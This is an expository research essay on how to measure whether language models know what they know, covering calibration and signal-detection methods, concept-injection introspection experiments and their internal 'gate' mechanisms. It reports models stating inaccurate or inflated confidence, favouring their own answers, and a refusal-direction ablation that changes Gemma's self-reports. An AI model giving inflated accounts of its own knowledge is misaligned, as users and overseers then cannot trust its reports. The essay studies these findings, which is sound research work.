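Neuroscientists already use this measure. Ritchie and Carlson (2016), in *Neural Decoding and “Inner” Psychophysics*, review an experiment in which people's brains were scanned while they looked at 92 pictures. Researchers trained a classifier on the scans to find the plane that best separated animate things from inanimate ones. Other people then categorised the same pictures, and they were faster on those that had evoked brain activity further from the plane, although most of the effect came from the animate ones. Ritchie and Carlson stress that a classifier's success doesn't show that the brain uses the same information, so they check distances against behaviour, and a probe on a language model needs the same check.

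In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) asked language models to report where their activations lay relative to a plane. They took sentences describing moral or immoral behaviour, projected each sentence's activations onto a chosen axis, and labelled it 1 or 0 according to which side of the median it fell on. After a series of labelled examples, the model had to label a new sentence. It did better with more examples, and best on an axis that separated moral from immoral sentences, but it performed well below an ideal observer. The design is attractive for studying margins because every sentence's distance from the boundary is known. However, the median is an arbitrary cutoff that the model has to infer from the examples, so some of its errors near the boundary could come from misplacing the cutoff rather than misreading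 its activations.

### Removing chance from the errors

A success rate describes many attempts, but experimenters often score a self-report against only one. A model might give its confidence as 70% and then get the answer right or wrong. If its true success rate is p and its stated confidence is q, the squared error is (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p. The expected squared error is therefore

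p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term (q − p)² measures the model's misjudgement of itself. The term p(1 − p) comes from chance in the answer, so perfect self-knowledge would not reduce it. Chance also causes errors in yes-or-no forecasts. A model with perfect self-knowledge would forecast success when p is above 50% and failure when it is below, and would still be wrong at a rate of min(p, 1 − p).

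| True success rate | Squared error, perfect self-knower | Yes-or-no error rate, perfect self-knower | Squared error, model that always says 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 5% | 0.77 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 30% | 0.57 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 50% | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 30% | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 5% | 0.05 |

Even a model that knows its own success rates perfectly has its largest raw errors on questions it gets right 50% of the time. An experimenter who put the boundary at 50% would therefore see the pattern that a margin for error predicts, even though the model's self-knowledge had not failed. The model that always says 90% does worst on the hardest questions. Subtracting p(1 − p) from its raw errors makes this clearer, because the misjudgement that remains falls from 0.72 at a success rate of 5% to 0.04 at 70%.

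Comparing q with the estimated rate p̂ removes most of the effect of chance, but p̂ still has sampling error. This makes (q − p̂)² too large by p(1 − p)/n on average, an excess that again peaks when p is 50%. With 32 answers, the excess at that peak is 0.008, as much as a real misjudgement of 9 percentage points would add. Subtracting p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1) from (q − p̂)² corrects for it.

How much of the error is due to chance depends on what information the model has. Before it answers, it may have a 60% chance of being right. Once it has written "Sydney", the answer is wrong, so an experimenter who then asks "was that right?" has no chance error to subtract. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove that error can be split this way for a wide class of scoring rules, with the irreducible part depending on the information available.

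A well-calibrated model may still fail to distinguish easy questions from hard ones. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on half its questions and 10% on the other half, and always reports 50% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, since it is right half the time overall, but its expected squared error is 0.25, of which 0.09 comes from chance and 0.16 from not distinguishing the two halves. Squared error also varies with the difficulty of the test. As *PredictaBoard* (2025) points out, always predicting the overall success rate r gives an error of r(1 − r). That is 0.25 on a test where the model succeeds half the time and 0.09 on one where it succeeds 90% of the time, even though the predictions are equally uninformative on both.

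### Sensitivity, criterion and sham runs

Error rates also mix up how well a model distinguishes two conditions with how readily it says "yes". Signal detection theory separates them using the hit rate H, which is the share of "yes" answers when the condition holds, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of "yes" answers when it doesn't. If z is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ, sensitivity and criterion are

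d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

A positive c means the model is biased against answering "yes". In a test of when to call a software tool, reported in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), but Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples.

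The three invented models below are each asked about 100 injections and 100 sham runs, in which nothing was injected.

| Model | "Yes" after an injection | "Yes" after a sham | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 16 | 2.0 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 2 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| C | 84 | 84 | 0 | −1.0 |

Models A and B distinguish injections from shams about equally well, but B needs more evidence before it answers "yes". Models A and C answer "yes" equally often after injections, but C does so just as often when nothing has been injected, so the experimenter needs sham runs to tell them apart. For this reason, Ferrara pairs every intervention with a sham run on the same item, and finds that none of eight open models beat chance.

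Sham runs don't remove every bias, because an injection might itself push a model towards "yes", whatever the question. Reversing the question helps correct for this. Dong and colleagues asked whether using a tool was a wise choice and, in other runs, whether it was a mistake. A preference b for the word "no" raises the apparent threshold to τ + b in the first wording and lowers it to τ − b in the second, so the average of the two is the threshold τ. In four of the 16 models they tested, a preference for "no" explained most or all of the apparent reluctance to use the tool, while the other twelve were reluctant even without that preference.

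d′ becomes unreliable at extreme rates. The formula gives infinity if H is 1 or F is 0, so *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the usual log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the number of trials of each kind. A perfect score then gives a d′ of about 5.2 with 100 trials of each kind and 6.6 with 1,000, a difference due only to the number of trials.

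Chance in a model's answers also lowers d′. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) asks models "Do you know the answer to the following question?" and counts a "yes" as a hit if the model's answer is correct and a false alarm if it is wrong. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of half the questions correctly and a 30% chance for each of the rest, and it says "yes" to exactly the 70% questions. Its self-knowledge is perfect, but its hit rate is 70%, its false-alarm rate is 30%, and its d′ is only 1.05.

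Another major limitation for margins is that the formula for c measures the criterion from the midpoint between the two conditions tested rather than from the boundary. If the injections all have a strength of 4 and the evidence grows in proportion to strength, c = 0 puts the criterion at a strength of 2, while the boundary is at 0. Locating the criterion relative to the boundary requires cases at known distances from the boundary.

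Dong and colleagues built such a scale for physical situations. A rule scores how much closer a tool brings something to its normal state, so a humidifier gets +2 in a very dry room and −2 in a dangerously wet one. The right answer is "yes" when the score is above zero. They then fitted a curve to each model's answers to find the score at which the model says "yes" half the time. This point was above zero for 18 of the 21 models where they could determine it well. But the models mostly responded to the sign of the score and not its size. Their rate of "yes" answers jumped between −1 and 0 and was flat on either side. In nine of the 21 models the rate never reached one half, so the crossing point was an extrapolation. A scale can therefore be correct by its own rule without matching the evidence that varies inside a model.

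### The circularity problem

An experimenter could define the boundary as the injection strength at which the model says "yes" half the time. Half the answers at that strength are then wrong by definition, so the experimenter will inevitably find that the model errs most often near the boundary. The method also hides a model's reluctance to say "yes", because it puts the boundary wherever the model's criterion is.

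The circularity can be harder to spot when an experimenter defines knowledge by the same token probabilities that shape the model's report, or trains a probe on the model's own "yes" and "no" answers. Trying boundaries of 50%, 60% and 70% and publishing the one with the clearest peak is a milder form of the same mistake.

The remedy is to locate the boundary without using the reports. For an injection, the boundary is zero by construction. For a success rate, the experimenter can fix any figure in advance and check it against an answer key. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) uses mechanics to locate the point at which engineering designs fail, then tests models on designs at set margins from it. The same method would also work for self-reports.

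A probe's plane needs to be estimated on different data from the data used to measure distances to it. *Empirically Identifying and Computationally Modeling the Brain–Behavior Relationship for Human Scene Categorization* estimated the plane by cross-validation and took reaction times from different trials. It also compared the distances with reaction times from an unrelated task, where no correlation was expected.

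### What a fair test needs

A fair test of "I know this" would fix a boundary in advance, say 70%, and include plenty of questions with success rates between 60% and 80%. Estimating each success rate with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points takes about 340 answers per question, which should be spread over several rewordings. In separate conversations, the experimenter would ask the model whether it would get each question right at least 70% of the time, then repeat this with a boundary of 90% and with the self-report question reversed. The experimenter should score each reply against the measured success rate, not a single attempt. The model should also do better than a program given only the text of the questions.

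For implanted concepts, the experimenter should vary the injection strength from zero upwards, run most trials at strengths where the model's answers are mixed, and convert the strengths to signal-to-noise ratios before combining concepts. Each prompt also needs a sham run and a run with a random vector whose effect on the output matches the concept vector's. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) adds prompt manipulations matched to the injections, because a model that only detects something odd will report both. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) scores only the first token of the reply, so the model cannot infer the injection from what it has already written.

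The results would give the width of the margin and a way to check it. If "yes" answers rise from 31% at strength 1 to 69% at strength 2, those strengths are one standard deviation of noise apart and the criterion is at 1.5. Misses should then fall to 1% at a strength of about 3.8, and about 7% of sham runs should produce a "yes". If almost no sham runs do, the noise is not normal with a constant spread, and the experimenter has to estimate the margin from the measured error rates instead of the formula.

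## Do models misjudge what they know mostly on questions of middling difficulty?

The results so far don't suggest that they do. In the clearest experiment, models' average confidence was furthest from their actual accuracy on the hardest questions, and other large errors depended on the topic or on how the experimenter presented an answer. But most of this evidence is either averaged over many questions or based on a single answer to each question. A brief search found no study that sorts questions by how often a model gets them right and then separates misjudgement from chance.

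### Training a model to predict whether it knows

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic asked whether a language model could learn to predict, from a question alone, whether it would answer correctly. They called this prediction P(IK), for the probability that "I know". Much of the later work builds on their experiments.

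For each question in TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia, they sampled 30 answers at a temperature of 1. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They gave the model an extra output for P(IK), separate from the one that produces words, and trained it along with the rest of the model. If the success rate is p and the prediction is q, the average training loss is

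−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

which is smallest when q equals p. The training therefore pushes P(IK) towards the success rate itself.

On new trivia questions, the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was very well calibrated. Its AUROC, the chance that a question it usually gets right has a higher P(IK) than one it usually gets wrong, was 0.864, compared with 0.5 for guessing. P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer.

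The predictions were worse on unfamiliar tasks. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) was far too low on nearly all of Lambada, a test of filling in a missing word, and its AUROC there was 0.606. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the trivia-only version was mostly underconfident, but a version trained on three more tasks (none of them GSM8K) was overconfident. The bias changed direction with the training data, which a displaced criterion would explain but a margin for error wouldn't. A displaced criterion can't fully explain the Lambada results, though, because shifting every prediction by the same amount wouldn't change the AUROC.

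P(IK) may also measure how hard a question is for models in general. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues trained two models of equal size on different text and compared their P(IK) on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average was 46% on the questions that only A got right and 41% on those that only B got right. Model B's average was 48% on the questions that only B got right and 41% on those that only A got right. The prediction therefore had a model-specific part, but it was small, and a separate program could have learned much of the rest from the text of the questions.

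None of these scores can show whether the errors were largest on questions of middling difficulty. Kadavath and colleagues calculated squared errors by counting every success rate above 50% as 1 and every other rate as 0. If a model gets a question right 47% of the time and its P(IK) is 47%, its squared error is 0.22, because the target is 0. If both are 5%, the squared error is only 0.0025. This scoring would produce a peak at 50% even if a model's P(IK) always matched its success rate. The calibration charts don't have this problem, but they group questions by P(IK) instead of by success rate, and the two groupings can give very different results.

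### The hard-easy effect

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested for this effect in 11 models from 2024 and 2025.

LifeEval is a test designed to vary the difficulty of a question without changing anything else about it. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at which the person will die, and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A wider range makes the question easier.

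American life tables give the right probability for any guess. Let qᵢ be the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age, and Sᵢ the chance of surviving from the stated age to age i. A guess of k with a range of r years on either side is then correct with probability

Σ Sᵢqᵢ, summed from i = k − r to k + r.

Michael and colleagues compared the stated confidence with this probability instead of with whether one person died, which removes the error due to chance.

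| Accepted range | Average stated confidence | Average actual probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% | 24.6 points too high |
| Within 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% | 11.5 points too low |

A straight line through these two averages would put stated confidence at about 29% plus 0.56 times the actual probability. On this line, confidence matches the actual probability at about 66% and becomes less accurate towards both ends. If models misjudged mostly questions of middling difficulty, the errors would instead be largest in the middle. However, an average difference of zero is compatible with large errors, since a model might be 30 points too high on half of the questions and 30 points too low on the others.

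Noise in a model's reading of its own knowledge could produce the middle peak. Suppose a model's estimate of its success rate is always off by one unit of log-odds, in either direction. A true rate of 50% would come out as 27% or 73%, and a rate of 95% as 88% or 98%. Measured in percentage points, the errors would be largest at 50%, whether we set the boundary for knowing at 50%, 70% or 90%. A peak in the errors of stated percentages would therefore not by itself establish a margin around any particular boundary.

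The simplest explanation of the LifeEval results is that confidence responds too little to difficulty. For each model, Michael and colleagues calculated how steeply overconfidence rises with difficulty. If the model's guesses are close to the best possible, a slope of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as the probability of success, and a slope of 1 means that it doesn't fall at all. Claude Haiku 3's confidence averaged 80% and barely fell as difficulty rose, giving a slope of 0.996. DeepSeek-R1's slope was only 0.053. The average slope was 0.168 for the five models that their developers market as reasoning models and 0.732 for the other six.

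Confidence that responds too little to the true success rate would also misplace the criterion for a yes-or-no report, which is the true rate at which the model starts to say "yes". Suppose a model's confidence follows the straight line above, and it answers "yes" whenever its confidence reaches the boundary in the question. Asked whether it will succeed at least 70% of the time, it would start to say "yes" at a true rate of about 73%, which is nearly right. With a boundary of 90% it would never say "yes", and with a boundary of 30% it would say "yes" at any true rate above about 2%. However precise its reading was, it would be wrong whenever the true rate fell between the boundary and its criterion.

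The hard-easy effect can appear even in a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose a model answers 20% of the questions correctly in one half of a test and 80% in the other half, and can tell which half a question belongs to three times out of four. When a question seems easy, the model will be right 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65% of the time, and when it seems hard, 35% of the time. If the model states those figures as its confidence, it is perfectly calibrated. But on the questions that really are hard, its average confidence is 0.75 × 35% + 0.25 × 65% = 42.5%, which is 22.5 points too high. On the easy ones it is 22.5 points too low. An experimenter would therefore find no error when grouping the questions by stated confidence, but a strong hard-easy effect when grouping them by success rate.

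Michael and colleagues consider this kind of regression to the mean the simplest explanation of the effect in people. But each LifeEval question includes the accepted range, so the models had the information they needed and used it too little.

LifeEval is a fairly weak test of self-knowledge, because a model that remembers life tables well could work out the right confidence without knowing anything about itself. Michael and colleagues also dropped 54 replies, across all their question sets, in which a model hedged with phrases such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure". Knowing how close those questions were to a boundary would help in looking for a margin for error.

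Comparisons between whole datasets are harder to interpret. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), the small model Qwen3 4B has a calibration error of 7 points on GSM8K, with 92% of answers right, and 26 points on TriviaQA, with 54% right. For Gemma3 4B, the errors are 12 points at 86% accuracy and 41 points at 53%. These figures don't establish a peak at middling difficulty, because a dataset with 54% accuracy need not contain any middling questions. The model could get about half of them right every time and the rest wrong every time. Neither model scored below 53% on any of the seven datasets, so the error might also have kept rising on harder material. Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the many BIG Bench tasks.

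Some results are more favourable to the models. In *Alvorada-Bench* (2025), a test based on Brazilian university entrance exams, models were right more than 90% of the time when they reported very low uncertainty, and less often as their uncertainty rose. This suggests that stated uncertainty is informative, but it doesn't show how far it is off at each success rate. The models' uncertainty also rose with difficulty, but this is weaker evidence because the difficulty was predicted rather than measured by success rate, and two predictions can agree and still be wrong.

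### Questions that nobody could answer

In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite error when they asked 15 models about things the models had no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The private set of 200 questions included 50 of this kind, each with four options, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

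The stronger models were right that they didn't know the answers, but they typically stated a confidence of about 25% when their guesses were correct far more often than that. Some guesses are easier than others, perhaps because kiosks are more often one colour than another, though the one human who took the test got only 28% of these questions right.

When guessing is easy, a model can have a high success rate without knowing the subject. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about 75% of the time, so it would pass a 70% boundary without knowing anything about composite numbers.

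If a model keeps stating 25% while its actual success rate varies, that fits a reply that depends on the type of question. A noisy reading would not produce this pattern. A separate program could probably recognise an unknowable question from its wording.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the worst-calibrated of the 15 models, is a more troubling example. Nearly all of its confidence figures were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. It was slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions but severely overconfident when asked to recall particular words from well-known books, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. It may have treated questions about famous books as answerable even when it could not recall the exact word. If so, its errors depended on how familiar the subject was rather than on how close its success rate was to a boundary.

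### Confident mistakes

Researchers call it a hallucination when a model invents a fact and states it fluently. A hallucination would be an error far from the boundary if the model expressed high confidence on a question it almost always gets wrong.

In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after they answered questions in trivia, maths and logic. Two annotators then sorted 200 of the wrong answers by type of mistake. Answers with invented facts had the highest average confidence, at 84% before answering and 76% after, while answers with faulty reasoning had the lowest.

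These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Annotators counted an answer as a hallucination only if the model stated the invented fact confidently, so the high confidence is not very surprising. Looking only at wrong answers is also misleading. Suppose a model correctly states a confidence of 84% on 1,000 questions that it has an 84% chance of getting right. It will still give about 160 wrong answers, all with 84% confidence, even though it judged its chances correctly. Kale collected one answer per question, so the hallucinations could have come from questions that the models usually get right. Showing that a hallucination was far from the boundary would require measuring how often the model answers that question correctly.

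Kale's experiments in Marathi, an Indian language, are better evidence that the topic matters. Translating the trivia questions from English raised calibration error, measured before the models answered, by only one point for GPT-5.4, to 21, and by five points for Claude, to 12. On 201 new questions about local events, taken from Marathi news reports, the error was 42 points for GPT-5.4 and 38 for Claude. The AUROC was 0.52 for GPT-5.4 and 0.56 for Claude, so their confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

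Kale cautions that the local questions also differ from the translated ones in other ways. If they were harder, the hard-easy effect could account for much of the larger calibration error. And if the models had roughly the same chance of success on every local question, even perfect self-knowledge would give an AUROC close to 0.5. We would expect these results if the models' confidence didn't reflect gaps in their local knowledge, but the results don't rule out these other explanations.

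In *PROOF*, Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues (2026) removed the right answer from 1,849 multiple-choice questions, which made "No correct option" the correct choice. Ministral 3 14B, one of the 18 models they tested, chose a false answer on 95.73% of these. On ordinary questions, the same model was almost perfectly calibrated on average, giving its chosen answers a probability of 54.67% and getting 52.38% right. A model can therefore be well calibrated on average and still fail almost completely on one type of question. However, Chetvergov and colleagues measured confidence only on the ordinary questions, so the model may not have been confident in its false choices.

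Their most extreme case of apparent overconfidence is an artefact. Qwen2.5-7B gave its choices an average probability of 98% and got 7% of the questions right, but it mostly chose "I don't know", which was scored as wrong. These probabilities also come from the scores for the answer letters, not from any confidence the model stated.

### Trusting an answer because it is one's own

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether models favour their own answers by using the labels that mark whether the user or the model wrote each part of a chat. They took questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, presented each of the four options either as the model's answer or as the user's, and asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct.

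On average, six open-weight models were 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's, depending on how the experimenters asked for their confidence. This happened for both right and wrong answers. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in all four should add up to 100%. The totals averaged about 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and about 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, at 8 to 22 points.

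The result fits a displaced criterion, because the amount of evidence the model needs to endorse an answer depends on who appears to have given it. A difference in distance from a boundary can't explain the result, since the question and answer were the same in both conditions. Suppose a model outputs "I know this" whenever its confidence is at least 70%. If its confidence rose by 20 points, it would do the same for answers it would otherwise have rated at 50%. The size of the shift varies greatly between models. When the experimenters asked for a percentage, the shift was 35 points for Qwen3 30B but less than 2 for Llama 3.1 70B.

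Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model trusts its own answers because it assumes it must have had a reason to give them. In the MMLU experiment, though, the experimenters assigned each option in turn, so the models hadn't chosen the answers. The prompts also differed slightly, with "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other. The bias persisted when the experimenters removed the options and asked open-ended questions, so it isn't limited to multiple choice.

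Kadavath and colleagues had earlier suggested an explanation much closer to a margin for error. When they asked models, without worked examples, whether the models' own sampled answers were true, the probability of "true" was typically near 50% and poorly calibrated. They suggested that a model's own answers might lie near its "decision boundary for validity", or that the model might be overconfident about them. Models of every size found answers from smaller models easier to judge, which fits the idea of a boundary, because a weaker model's mistakes are likely to be more obvious. The bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found probably doesn't explain these results, since the earlier prompts had no labels marking an answer as the model's own.

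Kadavath and colleagues did not measure how far any answer was from a boundary. Calibration improved when they added worked examples to the prompt, so some of the miscalibration probably arose because the models were unused to the format.

### Sorting questions by success rate

*Blind Spots* (2026) comes closest to the missing comparison. Each model reads a computer task and estimates its probability of success five times before attempting it. The experimenters average the five estimates and compare them with the model's success rate over repeated attempts at the same task. But they average the differences over all the tasks, so an estimate 30 points too high on one task cancels an estimate 30 points too low on another. They calculate squared errors from the outcomes of individual attempts, so those errors include chance variation.

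Both they and Kadavath and colleagues collected data that could answer the question. One could use half of the attempts at each task or question to sort it by success rate, and the other half to measure how far off the model's estimate was. Using the same attempts for both would create a false hard-easy effect, because a run of bad luck would make a question look harder and the model look more overconfident about it. One could then subtract the part of the squared error that comes from chance and plot the remaining misjudgement against the success rate.

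If confidence responds too little to difficulty, the estimates will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. If the estimates instead have noise of a constant size in log-odds, the errors will be largest on questions the model answers correctly about half the time, with about as many estimates too high as too low. In either case, finding the boundary for "I know this" would still require a yes-or-no question that specifies a success rate.

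## How strong must an implanted concept be before a model reports it?

Experimenters set the strength of an implanted concept, and any strength above zero counts as present, so they know how strong each missed concept was. Models miss most weak injections, as expected if detection has a noisy threshold. But the strength at which they start to report an injection varies by concept. They almost always answer "yes" for some concepts at a strength where they never do for others. Reports also get worse when injections are very strong.

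### Adding a concept and asking about it

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, introduced the method that later experimenters adapted. To obtain a vector for "bread", he gives a model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records its activations at one layer, on the last token before the reply. He does the same for many other words and subtracts their average:

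v = h(bread) − average of h(other words).

The subtraction removes what all these prompts share, such as the fact that the user is asking about something, and leaves mostly what is specific to bread.

In a new conversation, Lindsey tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. He then asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. On injection trials, he adds αv to the residual stream at the same layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply. The question is worded the same way on every trial, so the model can't get the answer from the text.

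Another language model judges the replies. In a successful reply, the model says that it detects a thought, names the right concept, and is coherent. It must also claim detection before it mentions the concept, because a model that has already written "bread" for no apparent reason could infer the injection from its own words. In one reply that Lindsey doesn't count as a success, the model first denied detecting anything, then wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and only then claimed to detect a thought.

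### Results for Claude

Lindsey injected 50 concepts into several Claude models. The most capable ones he tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, reported the injected concept on about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. Strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well. None of the publicly released models falsely reported an injected concept in 100 runs with no injection.

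With no false alarms in 100 runs, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3%. In the noisy-threshold model, a rate that low means the criterion is at least 1.9σ above zero. Many of the misses at low strength may therefore come from a high criterion for saying "yes".

At low strengths, the models usually denied detecting anything, and Lindsey suggests that these injections may have been too weak to notice. However, some concepts went unreported at strengths that were enough for others, which he considers a more genuine failure of introspection. In some replies, the model denied detecting a thought but the concept clearly affected its wording. After an injection of "ocean", one denial continued, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." A displaced criterion could explain this, since the concept was strong enough to influence the wording but not to change the answer. Alternatively,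 the concept might influence the wording through a route that the model doesn't use to answer the question.

Whether a model reports an injection depends on which vector is injected as well as how much it changes the activations. When Lindsey injected random vectors, Opus 4.1 reported none until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then it reported only 9 out of 100. At strength 4, subtracting a concept vector worked about as well as adding one.

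### Five hundred concepts in Gemma

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the same method on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, with 500 concepts at strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Any coherent "yes" counted as a detection, even if the model named the wrong concept. Gemma detected 10.8% of injections at strength 2 and 38.2% at strength 4, with no false alarms.

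A noisy threshold that matches these two figures has a criterion at a strength of about 4.6 and a σ of about 2.1. It implies false alarms on 1.5% of sham runs, close to the observed zero. But the zero depends on the wording. Macar and colleagues numbered their trials from 1 to 10 and found that some higher numbers caused false alarms. For example, "Trial 30" reliably made Gemma claim to detect a thought about apples.

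A "no" from Gemma is very little evidence against a weak injection. If half of the runs include an injection at strength 2, a "no" lowers the chance of one from 50% to 47%, while a "yes" makes one almost certain.

Detection rates also differ greatly between concepts, which the averages don't show. At strength 4, with 100 trials per concept, Gemma detected "Garlic" 100% of the time, "Trees" 97% and "Monuments" 0%. It detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 others. If every concept had the same true detection rate of 38%, about 95% of the measured rates would fall between 28% and 48%.

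The σ of 2.1 is not a good estimate of the noise in Gemma's readings. Even if each concept switched from "no" to "yes" at an exact strength, the average detection rate over all 500 concepts would rise gradually, because different concepts would switch at different strengths. A margin for error depends on how gradually detection rises for a single concept.

One of Macar and colleagues' experiments comes closer to measuring this. They averaged the vectors of the concepts that Gemma detected less than 32% of the time, then moved this average in steps towards the average for the other concepts, and past it. The detection rate followed an S-shaped curve, as the noisy-threshold model predicts, and reached 50% at 1.15 times the distance between the two averages, slightly beyond the second.

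The concepts Gemma detected most often tended to be concrete and vivid, such as garlic, thunderstorms and scorpions. Those it never detected included abstract ones such as irony and karma, but also pillows and silk. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", so a concept that is easy for one model may be hard for another. Vector length doesn't explain the differences in Gemma, since it detected longer vectors slightly less often (a correlation of −0.15).

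### How a "no" becomes a "yes"

Macar and colleagues used transcoders to find out how Gemma produces these answers. Transcoders are separately trained approximations of parts of a model. A transcoder breaks a layer's computation into many features, and each feature tends to respond to a particular kind of content.

Evidence carriers are one of two groups of features that matter here. They appear mostly in the layers immediately after the injection, and their activity rises as the injection gets stronger. Each responds to some concepts more than others. For example, one that responds to geological terms becomes active when the injected concept is "Granite". There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, and each has only a small effect.

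Gates are in later layers and push the model towards "No". The most important one normally responds to text that leads up to an emphatic "no". It is most active when nobody has injected anything. As an injection gets stronger, the evidence carriers suppress the gate, which lets the model say "yes".

A simplified formula shows how this would give each concept its own threshold. Suppose a gate's activity at strength s is

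G = g₀ − ks,

where g₀ is its activity without an injection and k is how effectively a concept's evidence carriers suppress it. If the model says "no" as long as G is above some level g*, the answer changes at

s = (g₀ − g*) / k.

A concept that suppresses the gate half as effectively needs twice the strength.

Macar and colleagues tested this account by changing the features directly. When they held the top gates (at most 200 features) at their uninjected values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they gave the gates their injected values in a run with no injection, Gemma claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time. Resetting evidence carriers reduced detection much more gradually, and they had to reset 441,000 to lower it from 38.6% to 13.8%. Resetting the 200 features that most directly promote "Yes" made no meaningful difference. In Gemma, then, a "yes"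 seems to depend mainly on suppressing the "No".

The gates are less suppressed for concepts that Gemma rarely detects, which could explain the difference between Trees and Monuments. But the most important gate's activity has a correlation of only −0.23 with detection, so on its own it accounts for about 5% of the variation.

A default "No" that evidence has to overcome resembles a conservative criterion. Macar and colleagues suspected that training models to refuse requests also teaches them to deny having thoughts, so they removed a direction associated with refusal from Gemma's activations. At strength 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The rates after the edit give a d′ of 1.8. If the original model had the same d′, its false-alarm rate would be about 0.1%, which would be hard to distinguish from zero. The edit could therefore have only moved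 the criterion, without improving how well Gemma distinguishes injections from sham runs. It left the gates' response to injections intact, so the gates can't be the only source of Gemma's reluctance.

### Gates made of attention heads

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues found a different kind of gate. Their prompt listed ten words or word fragments. They injected a concept at one of them, or at none of them, and the model had to answer with that item's label or with "none". They looked for the mechanism in attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

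In each of three small models, they found 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers that influence whether the model reports any position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer that influence which position it reports. To separate the two roles, they combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position with the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the position from the router heads' run on 38% to 40% of trials and the position from the gate heads' run on only 3% to 5%. Holding the gate heads' outputs at their values from a run without an injection suppressed many of the reports, even when the router heads still had the information about position.

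Macar and colleagues found that no single attention head mattered much, and that disabling a whole layer's attention had little effect. This may be compatible with Zou and colleagues' result, because the tasks differ. When a concept is injected at one earlier token, attention has to carry the signal to the token where the model answers. Macar and colleagues inject on later tokens too, including the one where the answer begins, so the signal is already there. Zou and colleagues also chose their 32 heads for their combined effect, which could be large even if each head's effect is small.

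To explain the differences between concepts, they compared those whose position the models reported accurately with those whose position the models mostly got wrong. An attention head multiplies a "query" at the current token by a "key" at each earlier token to get an attention score, which determines how much attention that earlier token receives. The injection changed the keys by only 8% to 22% more for the accurate concepts, but the gate heads' queries picked up that change 20% to 80% more strongly. The resulting change in the attention score at the right position was 1.8 to 5.3 times as large. Two injections of equal strength can therefore give the gate heads very different amounts of evidence.

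Random directions may be an extreme case. Zou and colleagues injected concepts by adding vectors three to six times as long as the activations already present. When they used random vectors that long, no model reported a position noticeably more often than when nothing was injected. They conclude that the models report injected concepts, not just any large disturbance. Their accuracy figures probably overstate how well the models would do with ordinary concepts, though, because they kept only the 300 best concepts from a large vocabulary.

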